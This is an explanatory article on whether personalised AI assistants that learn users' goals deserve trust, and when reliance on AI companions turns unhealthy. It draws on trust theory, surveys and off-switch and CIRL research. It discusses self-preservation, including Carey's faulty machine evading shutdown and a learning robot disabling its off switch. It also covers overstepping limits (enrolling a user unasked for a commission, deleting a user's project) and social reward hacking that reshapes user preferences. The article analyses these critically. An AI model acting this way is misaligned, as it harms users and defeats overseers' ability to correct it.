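# Trust in AI Assistants That Know Their Users, and When Reliance on AI Companions Becomes Unhealthy

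## What it means to trust or depend on a chatbot

An AI assistant is a program, usually running on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are well-known examples. Many assistants now store information about each user and adapt later answers to it, which is called personalisation. People use them mostly to look things up and get work done, but many also talk to them about their marriages, money and moods. A chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support is an AI companion, whether or not its maker built it for that purpose.

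Technology companies and some researchers argue that an assistant that learns a person's goals becomes something the person can depend on. "Depend on" can mean several things that can occur separately, so it helps to distinguish them before assessing this claim.

A woman who works in a payroll office might talk to the same assistant most evenings for a year. Its stored notes would cover her salary, her rent, her quarrels with her manager and a teaching course she once nearly signed up for. If she asked one night whether to leave her job, the assistant might mention the course, weigh it against her rent, and recommend that she resign. Such questions are common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 39% of Americans who use chatbots for personal matters or amusement had used one to think about their career or education.

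### Reliance and trust

The payroll clerk might act on that answer as she would on a weather forecast, because the assistant has been right about most things she could check. This is reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will work or behave in a certain way. She might also assume that the assistant means well by her. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier reserved the word "trust" for reliance on another's good will, as distinct from reliance on their habits, fears or self-interest.

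The difference between trusting someone and merely depending on them shows when something goes wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have had reason to be disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied only on his routine. Trust exposes a person to worse than disappointment. Baier described it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and added that the vulnerability could also be to a lack of good will.

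The two attitudes often mix. In another of Baier's examples, a customer relies on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep the shopkeeper from selling poisoned food. The customer may also trust the shopkeeper to want customers unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not conflict with profit. Someone who subscribes to a commercial assistant is in much the same position, and the qualification about profit applies at least as strongly.

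Baier also held that people trust others with particular things. Someone who confides in a friend trusts her to listen and keep quiet, and may well resent her trying to fix the problem. The payroll clerk has trusted the assistant with knowledge of her affairs for a year. When she asks it whether to resign, she also trusts it with a say in how to run them, and its good record as a listener is weak evidence that it gives good career advice. Users do seem to make such distinctions. In the Elon survey, 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got from AI, while only 31% had that much trust that their conversations were private.

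### Grounds for trust

A person can feel a great deal of trust without good reason. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes what good reasons for trust are, and much of the later work on machines draws on it. The paper, which is about managers and employees, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Predictability alone is not enough to support this willingness. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment but have no reason to risk it.

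On this account, trust is supported by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in the domain at hand, and it does not transfer, so a good analyst may be bad at dealing with customers. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. For example, a mentor known to be skilled and honest may still have no attachment to a junior colleague, and may use a mistake the colleague confesses in whatever way helps the company most. A devoted mentor who does not understand the organisation can also seriously harm the colleague's career.

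Answering the job question well takes all of these qualities. Ability would include knowing the labour market and allowing for the lopsided picture of a job that a year of evening complaints gives. Integrity would require the chatbot to admit that the picture is lopsided. Benevolence is harder to judge. Mayer and colleagues proposed that it counts for more as a relationship goes on, because the truster gradually collects evidence of it. A year of kind replies looks like such evidence, but it proves less than a friend's replies would, because a company can train a chatbot to sound kind whatever the company's own interests are.

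In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See applied these ideas to autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Either can occur without the other, as when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, which falls short of what the system can do, leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills, for instance, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

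Users also have to calibrate their trust to each kind of question. If an assistant is excellent on notice periods but poor at judging whether a manager will ever change, a single level of trust will be too low for the first or too high for the second.

A ship's navigation system serves the ship, but it is less obvious whom a commercial assistant serves, and a standard that considers only capability leaves this out. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and need grounds for believing that each is competent and aligned with their values and interests. Alignment in this sense includes benevolence and integrity. The assistant must be able to do its job and act in the user's interests. The developer must have the skill to build such an assistant, and the motives and commitments to want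 to. All of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which build assistants, though their account is not especially comfortable for a developer because it makes the firm's incentives part of what a user should inspect.

Trust is warranted when it matches how competent the trusted party is and whose interests that party serves. Manzini and colleagues prefer the word "justified", but note that it is ambiguous, because a user's trust may be reasonable on the evidence she has even if the assistant doesn't deserve it. Developers know far more than users do about what an assistant optimises for, so the trust that is reasonable for a user could differ widely from the trust the assistant deserves.

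Whether a user trusts an assistant and whether it deserves trust can therefore vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | Trustworthy assistant | Untrustworthy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **User trusts it** | The payroll clerk acts on an accurate account of her notice period and savings, from an assistant whose maker gains nothing from her choice. | A user lets an assistant book a holiday to suit her tastes, while its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. |
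| **User does not trust it** | A man who remembers the errors of an older version refuses a sound assistant's help with a benefits claim, and misses money he could have had. | A patient ignores medical advice from an assistant whose developers trained it on a forum where laypeople discuss their ailments. |

The holiday and medical forum examples come from Manzini and colleagues. The holiday is more worrying because the traveller may have a pleasant week and never find out that their trust was misplaced. Unwarranted distrust also does harm, and Manzini and colleagues expect it to affect some groups more than others, such as older people or communities that earlier technologies left worse off. But a user who distrusts an assistant can still use it and check whatever matters.

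### Trusting a machine or trusting its maker

Some philosophers would reject the whole table. According to *Keep Trusting*, Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, in his view, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis likewise argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that talk of trust is misplaced for voice assistants.

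On Baier's definition, trust depends on good will or a commitment, and an assistant has neither, so a person who trusts one has made a category error and should settle for relying on it. On this view, a user who expects loyalty from a chatbot expects something it cannot give, and may become less careful in the meantime. Mitja Kara worries that the question then becomes how to make people want to trust a system, rather than whether it deserves trust.

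One answer is to loosen the definition of trust. *Caveat usor* (2023) grants that some forms of trust need a trusted party with feelings, motives or moral standing, but holds that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, in which we stop asking whether something is doing its job. People can take that attitude to software, and after a year of mostly good answers the payroll clerk may have slipped into it without noticing. Kara also cites Simion and Kelp's proposal that an AI system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable limits. This leaves open whose intentions determine the function. If the function is to keep people in conversation, a chatbot that does so reliably would fail the test only by breaching the ethical limits.

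The more useful reply, at least for assistants, is that people are trusting the maker. Manzini and colleagues describe trust in AI as derived from trust in those who designed, built or checked it. Developers have motives, can make commitments and can answer for breaking them. Lee and See had earlier made a similar change, replacing Mayer and colleagues' "benevolence" with "purpose", by which they meant the designers' intent.

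This reply seems right about where to look for grounds for trust, but a well-meaning firm can still make a badly behaved product, because an assistant can depart from its developer's goals by accident, as Manzini and colleagues note. The reply is also a poor description of what users feel. In the Elon survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and one respondent called it "my only real buddy that won't betray me". Yet *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't look as if people first trust the company and then extend that trust to the chatbot.

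The sceptics face a difficulty too, because reliance in the strict sense suits things that behave with law-like regularity, and Manzini and colleagues observe that AI systems often don't. The disagreement is probably partly about wording. Someone who quits her job on a chatbot's advice is vulnerable whether she calls this trust or reliance, and on either view she should want to know how good the advice is and who profits from it.

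### Companion apps, general assistants and how many people use them

Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer AI characters for companionship, but most companion use seems to happen on general assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, conducted before a month-long trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT was the usual choice, at 68%, compared with 5% for AI designed for companionship.

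Newer surveys give different figures because their questions and respondents differ. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports on a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults. Among regular users of language models, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems or getting help with decisions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same February survey as Gottfried and colleagues, reports that 10% of all US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. About half of US adults do not use chatbots, so the share of chatbot users who seek emotional support or advice is nearer one in five.

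The figure in the Elon survey, from May 2026, is 27% of adult internet users, but its definition is broad and includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement, as two thirds of the group had. A fifth of the group had turned to one when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. Occasional emotional use seems to have become fairly common among people who use chatbots, while regular companionship still seems limited to a small minority. Even daily use is not necessarily unhealthy dependence, which is reliance that continues or grows even though it harms the user or displaces what they need. The exact test for such dependence is disputed.

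Younger adults are much more likely than older adults to turn to chatbots for emotional support and companionship. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots and 7% say they get companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over. Among American teenagers, 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to Pew figures reported in Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026).

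In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The kind of product matters for trust because someone who downloads Replika has usually decided to try an AI companion. The payroll clerk may never have made that decision. She may have started by asking about spreadsheet formulas, found the answers good, and asked about her manager a few months later, when she was already in the habit of believing what she read.

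## The argument that an AI which learns your goals becomes dependable

After a year of evening conversations, the payroll clerk's assistant has a fairly detailed record of what she earns, what annoys her and what she once hoped to do instead. Advocates of personal AI see that record as a reason to trust the assistant more, though a cautious person might trust it less. They argue that a chatbot that knows nothing about her can only offer general advice, while one that has learned her goals can work towards them and would have no reason to work against her.

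### Who makes the claim

Meta has made the claim most prominently, in *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed in July 2025. It predicts that the most useful superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability) will be the kind that "knows us deeply, understands our goals" and helps us achieve them. Some of that knowledge would come from glasses that capture what their wearer sees and hears.

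Meta's longer statement of August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, promises everyone an agent, an AI that carries out tasks on its own. It would work day and night on its user's health, finances, career and relationships. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what they should. Zuckerberg complains that most laboratories use it to enforce one central set of values, and mentions a model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta would instead align each agent with its user, so that it shares "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits.

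Zuckerberg then argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, and will not trust agents that act against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, the companies must have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. This conclusion looks weak, because wide adoption would show only that people trust their agents, not that the agents deserve it, and users can catch only the faults they can see.

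In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern Branwen, who has written about AI for many years, argues that today's chatbots serve their owners, whose incentives are to sell advertising and subscriptions and eventually to replace the user. Branwen proposes a language model that keeps training on one person's emails, chat logs and other writing until it can emulate that person's personality, values and preferences. Branwen thinks such a model would be trustworthy because it would be an ally "by definition", with the same values and goals as the person it acts for. If the emulation is good enough, the argument goes, you can trust it as much as you trust yourself.

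A more modest version of the claim doesn't require superintelligence or a digital twin. People come to trust a colleague or a partner partly because that person remembers what matters to them and behaves differently after a mistake. An assistant might earn trust in the same way. If the clerk corrects it about the length of her notice period, it should still have the right length next week. Apologizing warmly and then repeating the error would probably damage her trust more than the error alone. This helps explain why people lose patience with forgetful chatbots. But a good memory is little evidence that an assistant serves its user's interests, since a good salesman also keeps careful notes on his customers. An assistant that remembers corrections will also retain anything it has misunderstood.

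Both Meta and Branwen have something to sell. Meta plans a free agent for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Branwen has founded a startup, Guardian Angel Intelligence, and thinks designers should aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. In the summer of 2026, Branwen was still exploring the simplest prototype, using a large archive of personal writing. A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but nobody has yet shown that a guardian angel is trustworthy in use, so for now only reasoning supports the claim.

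### The argument in steps

Neither Meta nor Branwen lays the reasoning out formally. Something like the following seems to underlie both.

1. The assistant learns the user's goals accurately.
2. It acts to advance those goals, and no one else's goals compete with them.
3. The goals it has learned are ones the user would endorse on reflection.
4. The goals stay the user's own, and the assistant does not reshape them while it learns them.
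5. Where the assistant is still unsure, it asks, and it accepts correction.
6. So the user can depend on it.

The learning itself gets most of the attention, and separate empirical research covers how accurately assistants do it. But even a perfect account of the clerk's goals would not support the rest of the list. The most careful support comes from mathematics that predates ChatGPT, and Branwen appeals to it directly.

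### A reward that only the human knows

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a game for two players, a human and a robot. At each step both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and both then receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ (theta), which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does.

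The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so the robot gains from learning θ and the human gains from teaching it. Nobody has to separately instruct the robot to be curious or the human to explain things clearly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind this kind of design: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it begins uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

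Here, a robot "shares" a person's goal by serving it rather than copying it. If the robot learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, it should help them get coffee, not want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot one fixed aim, to do well by the human, and let it learn what that involves.

Their office-supplies example shows why teaching matters. Suppose each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A user whose θ is 0.52 likes paperclips very slightly more. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot with no earlier idea of her taste will conclude that she favours paperclips and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of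 each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that expects to be taught will read this as a sign of balanced tastes and make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

A robot can therefore learn more from a person who is trying to teach it than from one who is simply going about their life. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in larger problems, using a method that no longer required the human to be perfectly rational. The simulated human did better when it taught and the robot interpreted its actions as teaching. The payroll clerk was not teaching anyone when she spent her evenings complaining about her manager. An assistant that treats her complaints as a demonstration of her goals may conclude that she wants to leave, when she mostly wanted to complain.

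### Why an uncertain machine defers

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same idea to ask when a machine would let a person stop it. The usual worry is that a machine with a fixed objective will resist, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

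The game also covers an assistant that must choose between acting and asking. Suppose the clerk's assistant could enrol her on the teaching course, applications close tonight, and the deposit is not refundable. To use invented numbers, enrolment is worth +10 to her if she wants the course and −20 if she doesn't. Given everything she has said, the assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that she wants it.

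If it enrols her without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it asks, and she always knows what she wants, she agrees only in the good cases, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Asking is worth 6 more than enrolling her without asking because her refusal removes the 30% chance of losing 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting alone or shutting down, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for the human. The robot doesn't need a rule telling it to obey, because its only aim is to give the human what they want, and a refusal is evidence of what that is. This is the advocates' best argument, because it makes correction part of pursuing the user's goals.

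It depends on the human being a good judge, however. Let the clerk give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the course would suit her or not. In the good cases she now gains 10 only when she answers correctly, and in the bad cases she loses 20 whenever she answers wrongly. The value of asking becomes

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

Asking is still better than acting until *e* passes 6/13, or about 46%, so the assistant should consult her even if she is nearly as unreliable as a coin toss.

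Now let another year go by, in which the assistant becomes 98% sure that she wants the course. Nothing else changes.

| | Assistant 70% sure | Assistant 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol her without asking | 1 | 9.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, if she never errs | 7 | 9.8 |
| Ask, if she errs with probability *e* | 7 − 13*e* | 9.8 − 10.2*e* |
| Error rate above which acting scores higher | about 46% | about 4% |

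The confident assistant should act without asking if it thinks she would answer wrongly more than about one time in 25. Many people answering a notification late at night would be wrong more often than that. If the assistant were completely sure, any chance that she would answer wrongly would be enough for it to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

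A constant error rate is a simplification. In the paper the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the robot's belief about the value of its action is a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for the human, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by deferring when Δ is above zero. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices match their interests. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the interruptions came at random.

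Deference is sometimes the wrong policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The car has a good enough estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. A personal assistant that treats a tired or distressed user somewhat like the toddler is applying the same reasoning. It might occasionally be right, but most adults would object to being treated this way.

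### When the machine is sure and wrong

If the assistant's 98% estimate is accurate, acting unasked serves the clerk on average, at least by the game's measure. It becomes a problem when the assistant is confident but mistaken, which *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates with some small games.

In these games, θ represents what the human wants and is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so the faulty machine always takes the risky action. It can still learn about θ from the human's instructions, but nothing it learns would change its choice. In 5% of games, the fault coincides with θ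 = 1 and the human loses 50. These losses alone average 2.5 per game across all games, more than the 2 that the human can gain at best.

Adding a shutdown button did not help, because the faulty machine had no incentive to obey it. Carey then hard-wired the machine to stop on command, which made the game worth 0.9 to the human, but the benefit disappeared when the machine could avoid the point where the button worked. The deference theorem holds only if the machine's uncertainty covers everything that could matter, including errors in its own design, which Carey thinks is too much to expect of real engineers.

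A personal assistant could have a similar fault without a typing error. Suppose its designers reasonably assumed that the more people complain about a job, the more they want to leave it. Each evening of complaints makes the assistant surer that the clerk wants to leave. When she says she would rather stay, it can attribute this to the fear of change it has also read about in her messages. More conversation will not correct the assistant, because it interprets everything she says using the mistaken assumption.

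Even without a fault of this kind, learning weakens the case for deference. The assistant defers because the user knows something it doesn't, but it can learn this by watching the user. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It may do no harm if the assistant has learned the right goals, but an assistant that has learned the wrong ones will be hard to stop. The assistant might resist being switched off even earlier, because a system that expects to learn more has a reason to stay on until it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants, it may do best to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide.

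Learning a user's goals makes an AI more useful but not necessarily more dependable, because it also reduces the uncertainty that keeps the AI correctable. Making the assistant permanently unsure would not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had many actions to choose from. The assistant should therefore be well calibrated, so that when it is 98% sure, it is wrong only 2% of the time.

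Researchers have made some progress on building this into language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR. It lists several guesses about what an ambiguous request means, simulates the answers a user might give to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In household planning tasks, with a language model playing the user, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A system trained specially to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did somewhat better than an assistant that always asked. When the simulated user could easily correct a finished answer, REVOIR often calculated that a question would add nothing. That seems sensible for a trivia question but less so for a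 resignation letter.

These results suggest that an assistant can weigh asking against acting roughly as the theory recommends, but they don't show that assistants do this by default. The ordinary reasoning models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. Even the best result left more than 40% of the simulated users' preferences unmet, so such an assistant ought to remain fairly uncertain about what its user wants.

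### Knowing goals and serving them

Knowing someone's goals makes it easier to help them and to exploit them. A con artist, for example, studies what a victim wants more closely than most friends do. Anyone making this argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that the assistant will help.

Branwen's reason is that the model will be a copy of the user. This makes guardian angels differ from the robot in the formal theory, even though Branwen describes them in the theory's terms. That robot serves the human's wish for coffee without coming to want coffee itself, but a model that imitates the user's preferences may acquire wants of its own. In a discussion of *Guardian Angels* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one commenter pointed out that many preferences refer to the person who holds them. If an ambitious man wants to be the most admired person in his field, a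 faithful copy might want the admiration for itself and treat him as a rival.

The same commenter objected to Branwen's promise that the model would produce the user's outputs "but with higher quality", arguing that making a cleverer copy of someone that is loyal to the original, without distorting its values, would amount to solving most of the alignment problem. Branwen could answer that a guardian angel would also learn from its user's corrections that it is working for someone else. That may well be true, but then the loyalty comes from the corrections, and the claim that the model is an ally "by definition" doesn't explain it.

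Meta's version raises the question of whose goals the assistant serves. The formal theory does not address this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot with an employee, who has desires of their own that an employer must manage through pay and incentives. In AI, they say, misalignment arises entirely because the human has information the machine lacks, and if we could write down the correct reward, we could program it in. That is true when the people who program the machine want it to serve its user, but a commercial provider might be able to write down the user's reward and still prefer to add a term for its own interests.

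In the enrolment example, suppose the college pays a commission for each new student, and the assistant's objective counts the commission along with the clerk's interests. If the commission counts for more than the 20 she stands to lose, the assistant does better to enrol her without asking, even if she never errs, because the commission would be lost if she refused. If she errs one time in ten, a commission of about 14 is enough when the assistant is 70% sure. The assistant would still understand her goals as well as before. How providers behave in practice is a factual question, but the theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the machine has no objective except the user's.

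### Which of a person's wants count

The theory assumes that a person has a single set of preferences and tends to act on them, but most people are less consistent than that. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion asked what a guardian angel should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. It could help her find better odds, or treat the betting as a lapse and help her stop, and she wants both in some way. Someone who is losing their faith or leaving a marriage may want help to stay committed one month and help to leave the next. The contributor was sympathetic to Branwen's idea and hoped it would work for people who struggle to act on their longer-term aims.

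Behaviour is a poor guide in these cases because it doesn't show whether people are glad of what they did. The clerk opens the app most evenings to complain. An observer could infer that complaining is one of her goals, and in a sense it is, but she might be dismayed to find that her assistant had adapted mainly to serve that goal.

A correct prediction also doesn't give an agent permission to act on it. One commenter imagined an agent that deletes a project from its user's computer to free up storage because it predicts the user will never finish it. Even if the prediction was accurate, the user would have good reason to be angry, because they had not decided to abandon the project.

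*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a conflict between a person's present and future selves. An assistant that satisfies every immediate want may leave its user less able to do things for themselves. One that aims at their long-term growth may have to make some things harder on purpose, and someone then has to decide how much present discomfort the future benefit is worth. Zuckerberg's answer is that people should decide for themselves what matters in their lives. That is a good reason for Meta not to decide for them, but it does not settle whether the agent should follow the decision the bettor makes at midnight or the one she makes the next morning.

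### Goals that change while the assistant learns them

In the formal definition of the game, the human has a fixed θ from the start, and the robot's task is to learn it. Kirk and colleagues argue that human preferences change, and that a long relationship with an AI makes the assumption of fixed preferences even less accurate. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and the user's social and emotional life influence each other.

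Alignment, as they describe it, needs a statement or demonstration of what the person wants and a signal of whether the AI has provided it. A close relationship can alter both, in which case the system is learning from evidence it helped to produce. The clerk's conversations with the assistant may change what she wants, and she may rate its answers more generously because she has grown fond of it.

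Personalisation should strengthen the effect. Kirk and colleagues point out that an assistant with a memory has a continuous history with its user and becomes difficult to replace, as in human relationships. People are also more willing to take advice from those they feel close to. An assistant that remembers the clerk's quarrels would have more influence over what she decides to want than a search engine.

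This influence can harm users without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise a short-term measure, such as conversation length or user ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. For example, helping the clerk change careers would be slow and might fail, while giving her a pleasant half-hour of sympathy each evening is easy. If her ambition fades and she comes to look forward to the half-hour instead, the system will be serving her current goals faithfully, and she may well say so. If it is scored on her satisfaction, it will also appear to have improved.

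Kirk and colleagues' argument is mostly conceptual. They note that preference change of this kind has received surprisingly little empirical study, and that much of what researchers know about how people respond to social machines comes from single-session experiments. Some influence on a person's goals is also good. A good teacher changes what pupils want, and most pupils are later grateful. Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence. But this difficulty weakens the advocates' case more than their critics', because the advocates treat agreement with the user's goals as proof of good service.

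### How the advocates reply

Branwen answers several of these objections by having the guardian angel keep asking questions. When values conflict or a case is unclear, it can ask its principal and train on the answer, so it does not need a theory of what is good. It would ask many questions at first, then taper off to a few hard, informative ones each day. Branwen wants to take up little of the user's time, whereas many apps would count time spent as success, but insists that a guardian angel that never asks is not trustworthy. The method also allows for some drift in values, as long as it is slow and slight enough not to matter much within one human life.

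This proposal is better than leaving the assistant to act on a profile. It is close to the recommendation drawn from the off-switch game and has the same weakness. The assistant asks fewer questions as the model becomes more confident, so the proposal works only if that confidence is justified. Branwen proposes training several models on the same person and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. That should catch many gaps in the data, but it would be less likely to catch an assumption that all the models share, which is the kind of error that Carey's faulty machine could not detect in itself.

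Branwen proposes user ownership to keep the assistant from serving its provider. A guardian angel must not manipulate or guide its principal in any way that does not derive from the principal, and it must not have the developer's terms of service built into it. It would run on secure, dedicated servers that only the principal could reach, through encrypted connections. The company would raise little outside money and give its founders most of the votes, so that investors could not redirect it. These measures address the conflict of interest much more directly than a promise would, but the user has to trust the founders instead, and few people could afford the opening price. Other participants in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that rented servers have their own security risks, while supporters thought that encrypted hardware and competition between hosts could reduce them.

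Meta offers a private mode in which even the company could not see a user's information. That would keep what the clerk tells the assistant from being read or sold, but it would not change what the model had been trained to maximise. An assistant can steer someone towards a purchase even if nobody else reads the conversation.

Meta's stronger reply is that an assistant that doesn't follow the user's own goals has to follow someone else's idea of what is good for them. The refused letter about school tests shows how irritating that can be. Zuckerberg also thinks that people with competing aims, each with a capable agent, would keep one another in check better than a single set of approved values could. This is a serious objection to paternalism, and someone who thinks the clerk's assistant should discourage her from resigning ought to explain who gave it that authority. But the objection supports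 leaving decisions to users, and an assistant that gradually shapes what its user wants is not really doing that.

Supporters in the forum discussion suggested refining the model's picture of the user step by step, with the user's knowledge and consent, or buying from companies that build in firm limits. Branwen adds that a guardian angel should help its principal develop their ideals, not just preserve their present tastes. These steps would probably help, but success would still be hard to measure. Branwen proposes to judge a guardian angel by how well it predicts its principal, how often the principal endorses what it does and how little they need to edit its drafts. Those figures improve whether the model comes to resemble the person or the person comes to resemble the model. Branwen's design does include a permanent log of everything the principal has said, so someone could at least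 compare this year's answers with those from before the assistant arrived.

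## How assistants learn about a user, and how well

The advocates' argument assumes that an assistant can learn its user's goals accurately. In the formal games, the robot learns by watching a person act in a small, well-defined task, but a commercial assistant has to learn mostly from things people mention in passing.

### From a remark to an answer

Suppose the payroll clerk takes up running and types, "I'm training for a marathon but my knee hurts," because she wants to know whether to rest for a few days. The assistant answers her, and a memory system also has to identify which details in the message are worth keeping.

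The first step is extraction, in which a language model picks out statements that may matter later. Her remark contains a goal that will last until race day and a complaint that may be gone in two weeks. A well-designed system would save both with the date, since an undated note such as "runner with a bad knee" could make a brief complaint look permanent. The system then stores the result as a separate note or as a line in a longer summary. The original conversation usually stays in her chat history.

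Three weeks later she asks whether she could run 25 kilometres on Saturday. The underlying model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to supply what it needs. The software can attach a user profile, a short summary of her facts, preferences and goals, to every question. It can also search her stored notes. A common method turns the question and each note into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity between a question q and a note m is the cosine of the angle between them:

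cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The software picks the notes with the highest values. Her question about Saturday probably resembles the note about the marathon more than the note about the knee, although the knee is the better reason to be careful.

Finally, the software inserts the chosen notes into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from the notes and the question. An old note looks the same as a new one unless the system includes its date. If the answer doesn't account for her knee, the clerk can't easily tell whether the system never saved the complaint, failed to find it, or passed it to a model that didn't use it.

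### What the main assistants do

An assistant can draw on saved facts, past conversations or connected accounts. Its maker can also train the model on the user's data. These methods would handle information about the clerk's knee differently.

| Method | What it could know about the knee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | A short note, if the system wrote one | Notes leave out context and go stale |
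| Search over past chats | Her own words, if the search finds them | A differently worded question may miss them |
| Connected accounts, such as email | A race entry and a physiotherapy booking | Records show what happened, but often not why or for whom |
| Updating the model's weights | A general tendency towards cautious running advice | Nobody can easily inspect or delete a single fact |

ChatGPT's memory began with saved facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version relied on strong cues to save them, such as a request to remember a trip, and kept nothing else. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on many past chats to build a picture of the user. The version launched in mid-2026 also updates that picture over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes a trip the user has already taken. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT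 can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

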